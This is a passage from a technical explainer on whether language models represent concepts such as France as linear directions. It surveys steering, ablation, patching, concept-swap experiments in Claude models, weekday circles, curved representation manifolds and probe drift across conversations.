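If the model stops answering "Paris", it probably relied on information along *v*. If it still answers "Paris", the test is inconclusive, because another copy of the information may have been enough. If the directions for France and Europe overlap, removing the France direction also removes part of the model's representation of Europe, and the same applies to other overlapping concepts.

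Steering adds a direction instead:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Steering tests whether adding more of the France direction to the state is enough to change the answer. The researcher must choose the strength *α*, and a large value can push the state far outside the range the model normally produces. Chanin and colleagues combined removal and steering by subtracting one country's direction and adding another's.

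Patching takes the replacement from another prompt. We run the model on "The capital of China is", save the state at "China" after some layer, and copy it over the state at "France" in a run of the original prompt. The model produced the replacement itself, so we don't have to choose a strength. But the patch carries over everything that differs between the two states, including information about the spelling of the name. If the answer changes to "Beijing", we know that the state affects the answer, but not which direction in it is responsible. The choice of layer also matters, because a patch before the first layer has the same effect as typing "China" in the prompt.

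### The arithmetic of a swap

Gurnee and colleagues mostly used a swap, which exchanges the strengths of two concepts. Let *V* be a matrix whose two columns are the vectors for France and China. The edit is

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(*s*(*c*) − *c*)

Here *c* is the pair of strengths, and *s* swaps them. If France has strength 5 and China has strength 1, then *c* is (5, 1) and *s*(*c*) is (1, 5). The difference *s*(*c*) − *c* is (−4, 4), so the edit subtracts 4 units of France and adds 4 units of China.

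Gurnee and colleagues calculate the strengths as *c* = *V*⁺*h*, where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*. This finds the combination of the two vectors that comes closest to the state. Dot products would give the wrong strengths when the vectors overlap. Suppose both vectors have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.5, and the strengths are 5 for France and 1 for China. The dot products with the state are then 5.5 and 3.5, because each includes half of the other concept's strength. Exchanging them would change each strength by only 2 instead of 4. The pseudoinverse recovers the correct values of 5 and 1.

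The swap leaves everything perpendicular to both the France and China vectors unchanged, but concepts that overlap with them change a little. If the Europe direction has a cosine of 0.2 with France and 0 with China, the swap lowers the Europe reading by 0.8.

The researchers took the vectors from the J-lens, which estimates each token's direction from average effects over general text, rather than choosing them by testing edits on questions about France. They applied the swap at every token position and across a band of intermediate layers, because editing only one position would leave representations of France at other positions, which attention heads could copy back to the edited one.

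### One edit and four answers

The main test used prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency, such as "most people in France speak". Gurnee and colleagues made the same France-to-China swap each time, and the model's answers changed to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

Anthropic argues that if Claude had stored the country separately for each type of question, the edit could have changed at most one answer. This follows if the copies lie along different directions. If they shared a direction but sat at different tokens or layers, the edit could have changed them all, because it was applied across many tokens and layers at once. The result is good evidence that several computations can read the same direction, but it doesn't show that they all read it at the same token and layer.

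Gurnee and colleagues then tested 16 functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four examples, so every function allowed 12 swaps, for a total of 192. They counted a swap as successful if the new concept's answer became the most likely next token, and 76 swaps (40%) met this criterion. When the researchers doubled the amounts they subtracted and added, 101 swaps (53%) succeeded.

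Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Of the 96 month and animal swaps, 34 succeeded, with months doing better than animals. When a swap failed, the most likely token was usually still the answer for the original concept, but the answer for the new concept often appeared further down the list. The edit seems to have moved the state in the right direction but not far enough, which would explain why doubling its strength helped.

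### Why some swaps fail

A concept's strength before the edit predicted how well the swap would work. Gurnee and colleagues measured this strength as the cosine between the unedited state and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the position of the name and the position where the model answers. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest.

The formula suggests one reason, which is that a swap moves the state by the difference between two strengths. Strengths of 5 and 1 move it 4 units, but strengths of 0.5 and 0.3 move it only 0.2, which hardly changes it. A low initial strength can also mean that the model represents the concept elsewhere. For number words, the paper suggests that the model either computes with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't match the vectors for the number tokens. Other differences between the categories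 could also explain part of the pattern, since countries rank highest and number words lowest on both measures.

Swapping directions can also change a model's answers about numbers. In one test, a model was asked how many characters a line of text contained. Replacing the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same edit didn't change where the model broke the line when it only had to continue the text with lines of the same width.

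Names with several tokens cause a different problem, because the J-lens has vectors only for their fragments. Swapping the template lens's whole-word vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but editing the vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not.

### Changing a step that the prompt never mentions

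Every prompt in the France-to-China test contains the word "France", but in a two-step question the model has to work out the intermediate concept itself. For example, swapping spider for ant changed the model's completion of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the new concept's answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. J-lens vectors redirected answers substantially more often than the corresponding vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens.

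Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap works only because the spider vector already contains some of the answer "8". They also swapped the answers directly, and varied the layers in which they made each edit. If the spider vector worked by carrying the answer, both edits should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth.

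Nanda raises the possibility that the vector for Paris is close to the vector for France plus a general "capital city" vector, as in the analogies discussed earlier. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could then detect something French, detect the request for a capital, and add the two vectors, without first identifying France and then retrieving Paris. Replacing France with China in this sum would still give something close to Beijing.

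Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer, but under the additive shortcut the two should work about equally well. In his team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer worked better throughout the test of two-step facts. He thinks this happened because the questions were too easy and included pairs, such as France and Paris, that have a simple linear relation.

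Adding the same fixed vector to every country's vector can't give the exact vector for its continent, so this shortcut can't explain the change from "Europe" to "Asia". If it gave exactly Europe for both France and Germany, the two countries would have the same vector. An overlap between the directions for China and Asia could still contribute to the answer "Asia".

### The small part of the state that changes the answer

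The J-lens vectors for France and China can redirect answers, but other directions that represent the same countries might do so just as well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 90 two-step questions. They first found a direction for each unspoken concept without the J-lens. To do this, they averaged the model's states over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts.

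They split each of these vectors in two. The J-space part was the closest match that they could build from 25 J-lens vectors with positive strengths. It typically contained about 10–15% of the variance, which makes it roughly a third as long as the whole vector. Everything else was the remainder. The researchers then swapped concepts along one part at a time:

| What they swapped | Share of answers that followed the swap |
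|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept kept from re-entering the J-space | 6% |

The remainder can affect the J-space indirectly. If the researchers write China into the state along other directions, a later layer may use that information to add China to the J-space. To prevent this, they held the relevant J-space strengths at their values from an unedited run, at every position and layer. The state then represented the original country in the J-space and the new one outside it, and the model's answer rarely matched the new country.

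Part of the gap between 61% and 28% is expected, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output. The drop to 6% is more informative because it suggests that most of the remainder's effect also passes through the J-space.

In the earlier experiment, where the model thought of something and then named it, the remainders had a small effect. Keeping the concept out of the J-space reduced that effect to zero.

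### Why a model can recall a fact without the J-space

Another experiment seems to conflict with the France-to-China result. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's main contents from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested it on 14 tasks. At each position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and set the state's projection onto each of them to zero in a band of layers. They ran three versions, each covering a different range of layers.

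Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero in the heaviest version. But the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given passage. Anthropic's summary lists "recalling simple facts" among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. If so, why does a swap in the J-space change the answer to "The capital of France is"?

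A direction can redirect an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose "Paris" gets 6 points from components that read France in the J-space and 4 points from other routes. These invented scores show what each edit would do:

| Edit | "Paris" | "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Remove France from the J-space | 4 | 0 |
| Swap France for China in the J-space | 4 | 6 |

Removing France weakens "Paris" without strengthening another answer, so the answer stays the same. Swapping in another country strengthens a different answer enough to exceed the remaining support for "Paris". The additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, in which many components each contribute part of the answer's score, makes both results plausible. A two-step question may have no comparable second route to the answer, since the prompt doesn't name the country.

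The removal also left a good deal in place. To avoid blocking the answer directly, Gurnee and colleagues spared any token that was among the model's ten most likely outputs in an unedited run. For "The capital of France is", this rule would protect "Paris", so if the middle layers had already retrieved the capital, the edit would not remove it. The edit also left the layers before the chosen band unchanged, and in the older models that Geva and colleagues studied, early MLP layers played a large part in collecting facts about a subject.

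The small variance shares show that most of the France vector also lies outside the J-space. The split experiments suggest that this remainder has little effect on its own when the model names something it has thought of or answers a two-step question. They did not test one-step questions, where the remainder alone might be enough. Nanda adds that removing an imperfect direction removes only a fraction of the concept. Subtracting more of the direction could compensate, but would also amplify its errors.

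The evidence on simple recall is mixed. After the removal, the model scored well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a quiz that supplies no answer options or passage. Translation, summaries and sonnets declined similarly. Some TriviaQA questions may require more than one step, but the result makes it hard to say that one-step recall is generally independent of the J-space. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results.

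Whether a direction is necessary can also depend on the task and the layer. In another test, a sentence implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a country *not* described. The test had 63 such items, with various implied concepts. After the concept's vector was removed in the early part of the J-space's range of layers, the model could still name the concept when asked to, but it named the concept about five times as often as before when the task was to avoid it. Removing the same vector in later layers made the model less likely to name the concept in both tasks. The France direction therefore seems to help the model avoid saying "France" in the early layers and say it in the later ones.

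### Predicting where steering works

Researchers often choose a layer for steering by trial and error, or start in the middle of the model. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether the logit lens could show in advance where steering would work. Billa measured the share of prompts for which the logit lens's top token at a given layer is the correct answer, which we can call the layer's readability. To make a steering vector, Billa subtracted the mean activation on prompts with other answers from the mean activation on prompts with a chosen answer. Billa then added the vector to one layer at a time and measured how much it raised the probability of the chosen answer.

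The aim of one demonstration on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, was to turn answers about London into answers about Paris. Steering in the middle layer, where readability was zero, had no effect. With steering at layer 22, where readability was 20%, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In the 16-layer model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering in the middle layer also had no effect, but steering at layer 13 changed the model's answer for the capital of England to Paris.

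The relation also held across concepts. Billa compared 24 pairs of categories, such as Europe and Asia, in five models. The rank correlation between a concept's peak readability and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Part of this correlation is trivial, because concepts that were never readable also had almost no steering effect. Among concepts with a peak readability above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but stayed above 0.8 in the other three models.

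Billa compared layers using five larger groups of prompts, and the link between readability and steering effect was weakest for geography. This group covered capitals, continents and languages, with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Japan is located in". In Gemma-2-2B, readability and steering effect for this group had a correlation of 0.76 across layers. But both tend to rise with depth, and after controlling for depth the correlation was 0.37 (*p* = 0.067), which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The correlations for the other four groups remained significant.

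The method also picked the wrong layer for geography. Readability peaked at 28% in the last layer, where steering had only 0.1% of its best effect. Steering worked best three layers earlier. Leaving out the last layer solves the problem, and Billa's layer comparison does this because the logit lens behaves abnormally there in several models.

The accuracy of a logistic regression probe also failed to predict where steering would work. The probe classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. Each state contains 2,304 numbers, so a probe can often find some way to separate two groups. Billa concludes that steering with a difference in means works when the vector, passed through the unembedding, gives the desired token a high score.

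This doesn't rule out effective edits in middle layers. Billa's vectors push the model towards an answer, such as "Paris". The France-to-China swap changes the country that later layers use to work out the answer, so it should act earlier. This agrees with the two-step experiment, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer.

### Learning which direction to replace

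Another approach is to search directly for the directions that change the answer. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced one such method, distributed alignment search, in 2023. It begins with pairs of prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of China is". If *h* is a state from the France prompt and *g* is the corresponding state from the China prompt, the edit is

*h*′ = *h* + *QQ*ᵀ(*g* − *h*)

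The columns of *Q* are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The formula replaces the part of the France state that lies along these vectors with the matching part of the China state. This changes the state along a single direction if *Q* has one column, and replaces the whole state, as in ordinary patching, if *Q* has as many columns as the state has numbers.

Training adjusts *Q*, but not the model's weights, to make the edited France prompt produce "Beijing" as often as possible, and does the same for the other pairs. The researchers then test *Q* on new pairs. The method is called "distributed" because a concept can be spread over many neurons. RAVEL's best method for separating a city's attributes builds on the same idea.

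Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda objected later in 2023 that a search that rewards changed answers may find a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In a simple example, one number in the state is 1 for France and −1 for China, but it has no effect on later components. A second number does affect them, promoting "Paris" when positive and "Beijing" when negative, but it is always 0 in ordinary text. The model's answers depend on some other part of the state.

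The two numbers are then (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for China. The direction (1, 1)/√2 combines them. The France state has a component of 0.71 along this direction, and the China state has −0.71. Copying the China component into the France state gives (0, −1), and the negative second number makes the model more likely to answer "Beijing". The search would identify this direction as where the model stores the country, although the model normally uses neither number to answer.

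Patching each number separately would expose the mistake. Neither patch would have an effect, because the rest of the model doesn't use the first number and the second is the same in both states. Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in GPT-2 models, including in factual recall. They suggested that such pathways might explain why researchers could edit facts in layers other than those where causal tracing had located them.

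In a reply from January 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others argued that this test for illusions was too strict because it counts even some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the practical examples of illusions to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

The objection that an edit may work through a normally inactive pathway applies less to the France-to-China swap than to a trained search, because the swap's vectors come from general text and one edit works for several questions. Swaps also succeed most often when the original concept is already strong in the state, which there would be no reason to expect if they relied on such a pathway. Accuracy on two-step questions falls sharply when the J-space is removed, which is further evidence that the model normally uses it.

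The extra successes at double strength are weaker evidence. In the example with strengths of 5 and 1, a double swap leaves France at −3 and China at 9. The J-space allows only positive strengths, so the model may never produce such a state when it reads ordinary text.

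## Where a single fixed direction is the wrong description

The France-to-China swap changed answers about countries, but the same kind of swap never worked for number words, so finding a direction that works for one concept is little evidence that one will work for another. How serious such failures are depends on which version of the linear representation hypothesis is meant.

### Some concepts or all of them

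Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. In the weak version, which Smith considered well supported, networks represent some or many of their features this way. In the strong version, which Smith considered speculative, they represent all of them this way, or at least the vast majority.

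One clear exception refutes a claim about all features, but a claim about the vast majority is harder to test because nobody knows how to count a model's features. In the discussion below the post, Smith said an exception would be a mechanism that does a job in the model but is hard to express in terms of directions. In a later review of the post, Smith suggested that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title.

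The weak version is almost impossible to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can answer any exception by saying that it wasn't one of the "some". For the same reason, we can't use the weak version to determine whether France is a direction.

### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known exception. They grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. One group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months.

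If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day *k* sits at the point

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle with Monday at (1, 0), the first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Other directions in the plane can give each day a different value, but never in calendar order. No fixed vector can mean "one day later" in the way that one vector could roughly mean "the capital of", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps around the circle add up to zero.

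Each day still has its own direction. Only Monday, for example, has a first number above 0.8. The circle is therefore evidence against treating the day of the week as one quantity along a line, but not against a direction for Monday. Engels and colleagues call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat, two-dimensional part of the space, and Yao and colleagues classify it the same way.

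To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the state at "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and set everything else in that state to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a circle can exist in a model that can't do this arithmetic.

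Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and disagreed in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a day's state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

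They also used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the state at "Wednesday" halfway to the next day. This changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a separate early-to-late direction, away from the circle, changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

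Sentences that were uncertain about the day did not produce states in the gaps between days either. In "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state stayed close to the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days. The state was closer to the centre when the sentence balanced the days more evenly. We would expect this if each day had its own direction, with a strength that reflects confidence. The result looks more like seven directions that share a plane than a continuous circle, much as five features shared a plane in the pentagon of the toy networks.

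### Order stored as size, and states along a curve

Some much simpler networks depart even further from the fixed-direction description. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. Such a network reads one token at a time and keeps a single running state, so by the end of the sequence that state has to hold every token and its position.

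The smallest networks stored all the tokens in the same space at different sizes, like the digits of a decimal number. In 0.37, the 3 and the 7 lie along the same number line, so isolating the 7 requires subtracting 0.3 first, which multiplying by a constant can't do. These states have been compared to an onion because reading a token requires first removing the ones stored at larger sizes.

They tested this by editing the state to change a token at a chosen position. Two of the edits replaced a linear subspace, which held either one token or a pair of neighbouring tokens. The third added the difference between two token vectors, scaled to suit the position. The table gives the share of edits that produced exactly the right sequence:

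| Numbers in the state | One token per subspace | One pair per subspace | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

This result refutes the strong hypothesis for neural networks in general. It is weaker evidence about language models, since the networks were not transformers and learned only one artificial task. The larger networks also had a separate subspace for each position, which suggests that networks tend to use linear storage when they have enough capacity.

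Other concepts vary continuously, and the model's states for them can form a curve or a curved surface, which researchers call a manifold. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, developed a theory that relates the manifold's shape to the concept's structure. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied an example in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and after about a hundred numbers its predictions matched the curve's mean and spread. As they raised the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the model's states followed a bent path.

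The bend matters for steering. Suppose the states for means of 300, 500 and 700 are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Moving halfway along a straight line from the first state to the last gives (1, 0), but the state for 500 is (1, 1). In the experiment, a straight push towards 700 brought the predicted mean to 500 but also made the predictions much more spread out. Following the bend kept the spread closer to 100.

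Probes could still identify each mean, with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction worked well for the whole range, even though a good one existed at every point.

### What this means for a country and for its location

Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions reducible if one can rotate it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Their example of the first kind is latitude and longitude, and their example of the second is the breed of a dog.

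Countries, like dog breeds, have no natural cycle, and France doesn't lie halfway between two other countries the way 500 lies halfway between 300 and 700. The exceptions so far therefore give no specific reason to expect that France needs more than one direction. Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders is a better reason to doubt that one direction is enough.

Location needs at least two directions, and its geometry may be more complex than an accurate linear probe suggests. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace several of these shapes to one kind of regularity in text. For example, how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that in word embeddings, this kind of regularity produces a circle for months and a smooth curve for years, and they use it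 to explain why a linear probe can read the coordinates of cities. The shapes survived even when they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together.

A probe can therefore read latitude well even if the states for places lie on a curved surface. Editing a state is riskier, because a state halfway along the straight line from France to Japan may not represent a country in central Asia. It could lie off the surface, as in the experiment with means, or in a gap with no meaning, like the gaps between weekdays.

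### One vector for four tasks

The exceptions above concern how networks store particular concepts. Hewitt challenges two assumptions about how a model responds to directions in general. Chris Olah of Anthropic had set out both in July 2024. The first is that scaling up a vector strengthens the same concept, so doubling the France vector makes France more strongly present. The second is that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

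To test the first assumption, Hewitt trained a single direction together with four strengths. At each strength, the direction made an ordinary language model perform one of four tasks, such as writing responses with a negative tone, and not the other three. The second assumption fails in the experiment described earlier, where adding two steering vectors made the model perform a task unrelated to either.

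Thresholds in later layers make the first result possible. If *x* is the strength of the vector, three neurons can compute

ReLU(*x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 2) + ReLU(*x* − 3)

This is 1 when *x* is 2, and 0 when *x* is 1, 3 or 4. A model could use such a combination to start a task only at strength 2, and shifted copies could start other tasks at other strengths. A transformer's design doesn't require its response to grow steadily with the strength of a vector, though it may do so for many vectors over a limited range. For example, doubling the strength of Anthropic's swaps made more of them succeed.

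Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects, so one could object that they may be less natural than a difference in means or a sparse autoencoder feature. Hewitt sees no reason to call the other two more natural. He argues that an average of many states in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better with fewer side effects. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it precisely, and accepts that a good definition may exist.

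A vector that steers well may still not resemble anything the model produces by itself, so the reply only partly answers the objection. Gupta and colleagues measured how much small changes to a state affect later layers, which might help define naturalness. Earlier work had found that such changes tend to have little effect when the state is one the model normally produces, and more when the state is unusual. One could test whether Hewitt's steered states are unusually sensitive to small changes, although Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify normal states.

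Hewitt's experiments mean that anyone who adds a France vector at a new strength, or together with another vector, has to test the result. The experiments don't rule out a France direction that behaves linearly, and Hewitt says the same about directions in general.

### When a direction stops working

A direction that works well may work only under the conditions in which researchers found it, such as at a particular layer. Yao and colleagues point out that states from two layers can have the same number of entries but use different coordinates, so moving a direction from one layer to another requires an explicit map.

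In an example from Engels and colleagues, the way they found the weekday circle mattered as much as the layer. They fitted one circle directly to the states in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Editing layer 8 with this circle raised the new answer's score an average of 2.58 above the old answer's, but editing layer 6 with it left the two scores about equal. A second circle, fitted in the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8, gave the new answer a lead of 2.01 in layer 8 and 2.32 in layer 6. The two layers evidently represent weekdays in much the same way, so the first circle probably failed in layer 6 because it had fitted details specific to layer 8.

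The direction found also depends on the wording and language of the prompts, as it did for Noël's test-announcement directions and the "living room" feature of Kantamneni and colleagues. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven types of prompt on 36 datasets about a chatbot's behaviour and personality, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Different types gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these directions steered the model about equally well overall and tended to succeed or fail on the same datasets. A behaviour can therefore have several working directions rather than a single correct one.

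Braun mainly investigated why steering works for some behaviours and not others. Each steering vector was an average of differences between paired examples, and it worked more reliably when those differences pointed the same way. If two pairs differ by (3, 4) and (3, −4), for instance, the average is (3, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.6 with either difference. Steering was also more reliable when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The same checks would take little work for France. For example, one could compare the differences between matched France and Italy prompts before using their average to steer.

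A direction can also change its meaning within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then placed the questions after conversations of various lengths and measured

margin = the sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

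The margin is positive when the probe still ranks true answers above false ones, and negative when it ranks false answers higher.

Their first test was a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave false answers. The margin turned negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data. The new probe worked on opposite day but failed in two other conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model claimed spiritual powers. In both, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

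The model's answers changed in parallel. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. When the conversation was an argument between two chatbots, the probe's readings flipped back and forth as the model switched between the two sides. Science fiction stories presented as the model's own writing had much less effect. The smaller Gemma 3 models changed less, and the 4-billion-parameter model changed little. In separate tests, adding the same vector could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

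Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing. They recorded the model's activations after it had read the answer, so they could not establish whether it uses the direction they studied to choose an answer. They also did not test countries. A direction for "this claim about France is true" could plausibly flip during a role-play set in an invented France. A direction for "this text is about France" seems less likely to flip, since the text would still be about France.

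Further training can also move a direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The direction that separated reasoning questions from factual ones turned by about 63 degrees (a cosine of 0.45), although a new probe on the trained model still separated them perfectly. The task was easy, since word frequencies alone gave an AUC of 0.99, but the result shows why a France direction found in one version of a model needs checking in the next.

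### A claim about France that could fail

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that makes these conditions part of the claim. In addition to naming the model, the layer, the concept and the set of texts, one has to say whether the claim is about formation or use. Formation means that the model builds a state from which the concept is linearly readable. Formally, there must be a matrix *W* and a vector *b* for which

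average over the texts of loss(*Wh* + *b*, correct label) ≤ *ε*

The loss measures the error on one text, and *ε* is the largest average error we will accept. The model counts as using this representation if a specified edit to it changes the model's output in the way we would expect from the concept.

The definition also covers concepts that need more than one direction, because *W* can have several rows. The weekday circle, for example, qualifies with two. Showing that a concept is represented by a single direction requires limiting *W* to one row, and showing that this direction is fixed requires testing that row on texts unlike the ones used to find it.

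For France, such a claim could have two parts, with thresholds chosen only for illustration:

- **Formation.** In layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, at the final token of English questions about a country's capital, language or currency, one vector and one threshold separate questions about France from questions about thirty other countries. They do so with at least 95% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, on sentence patterns that played no part in fitting them.
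- **Use.** At the same layer and token, subtracting another country's difference in means and adding the one for France changes the model's answer to the correct one for France. This works in at least half of the questions that the model originally answered correctly and for which the two countries have different answers, for each of the three kinds of question.

This claim is narrower than "France is a direction", but an experiment can show whether it is true. Either part could be false while the other is true. If accuracy fell to 80% on new sentence patterns, the formation claim would be false. If the edit produced "Paris" but left answers about language unchanged, the use claim would be false, and the vector would probably represent the capital more than the country. Neither result would show what happens in layer 20, in French prompts or in another model.

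In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors encode their concepts, using 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT. Shukla reasoned that if a vector encodes a concept, breaking it down into sparse autoencoder features should recover the feature for that concept. Across four steering methods and five layers, the right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. The vectors may not encode the concepts, or the autoencoders may have split or missed the relevant features.

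### Why the middle layers?

The proofs that concepts should form linear directions cover only the last layer, while the clearest experimental evidence comes from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy in which probes and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28. The nonlinear representations in their survey, such as a spiral for numbers, appeared most often in the last layer, where the proofs apply.

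Part of the difference may come from the last layer's role in predicting the next token. At "is" in "The capital of France is", the last state has to favour "Paris", and it no longer has to represent France once the model has found the capital. That could explain why a France direction would fade towards the end. It doesn't explain why the direction should be linear in the middle layers, since later layers could in principle decode something more complicated. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem.
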